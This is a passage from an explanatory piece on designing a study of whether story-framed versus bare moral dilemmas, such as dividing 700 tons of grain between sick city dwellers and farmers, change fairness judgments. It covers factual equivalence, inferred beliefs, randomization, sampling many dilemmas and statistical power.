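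Both texts must contain the same facts. A bare version of the grain dilemma might say that you rule a kingdom with 700 tons of grain, that many city people are too ill to work and ask for 75%, and that farmers need 40% to sow next year's crop. The story could add names, a scene and a speech, but not a new circumstance such as another famine. Carron and colleagues matched their dilemmas, but even their stories included a sentence, missing from the bare questions, saying that the sacrifice was the only way to save the five. *Framing Matters* (2026) is a useful model because it scores its rewritten scenarios partly on whether they preserve the facts and avoid arguing for an answer.

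Readers may also infer facts that neither text states. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the example that readers who are told a country is "a democracy" become more likely to place it in Europe. Random assignment does not prevent this, because the description itself changes what people believe. Dafoe and colleagues recommend asking about such beliefs, so researchers here could ask readers how many people live in the city and on the farms. If readers of the story imagine more farmers, that belief might explain their answers. Stating the populations in both versions would remove this difference, but not differences in other beliefs.

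All four versions should ask which division is fairest and offer the same answers, such as 75–25, 60–40, 50–50 and a box for another division. Researchers would then count the actual shares and would not need the labels Equal and Proportional. Each participant would judge several different dilemmas in random order, half of them, chosen at random, told as stories. Half of the participants, also chosen at random, should justify every answer, and the rest should justify none.

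The study would also need many dilemmas. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* explains that adding participants usually cannot bring the chance of detecting an effect close to 100% if the set of stimuli stays the same. It cites research on the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to take bigger risks than individuals. That research relied almost entirely on one set of problems, which later proved highly unrepresentative.

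Suppose stories raise the share choosing a 50–50 division by 10 percentage points on average, but the effect varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 15 points. With three dilemmas, the standard error of the average can't fall below 15/√3, or 8.7 points, however many people take part. With 30 dilemmas, the minimum is 2.7 points. If each person judged eight of the 30 and answers were split about evenly, roughly 280 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the story effect at the 5% level. Detecting an equally large and variable effect of justifications would take about 480 people, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers, because that comparison is between different people. Detecting a 10-point increase in the story effect when people also justify their answers would take about 1,100. The analysis must treat the dilemmas as a sample, as *Treating stimuli as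 a random factor in social psychology* (2012) urges, or it will make the results look more certain than they are.

Even this study would show only whether stories change answers. To find out whether empathy is the reason, researchers would have to measure it. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) similarly measured respect and trust, and found both higher among readers of stories about people's experiences than among readers of stories made up mostly of opinions. In the grain dilemma, researchers could ask participants how much they felt for the sick city people and, separately, for the farmers. The participant from a little village might answer the two questions very differently.
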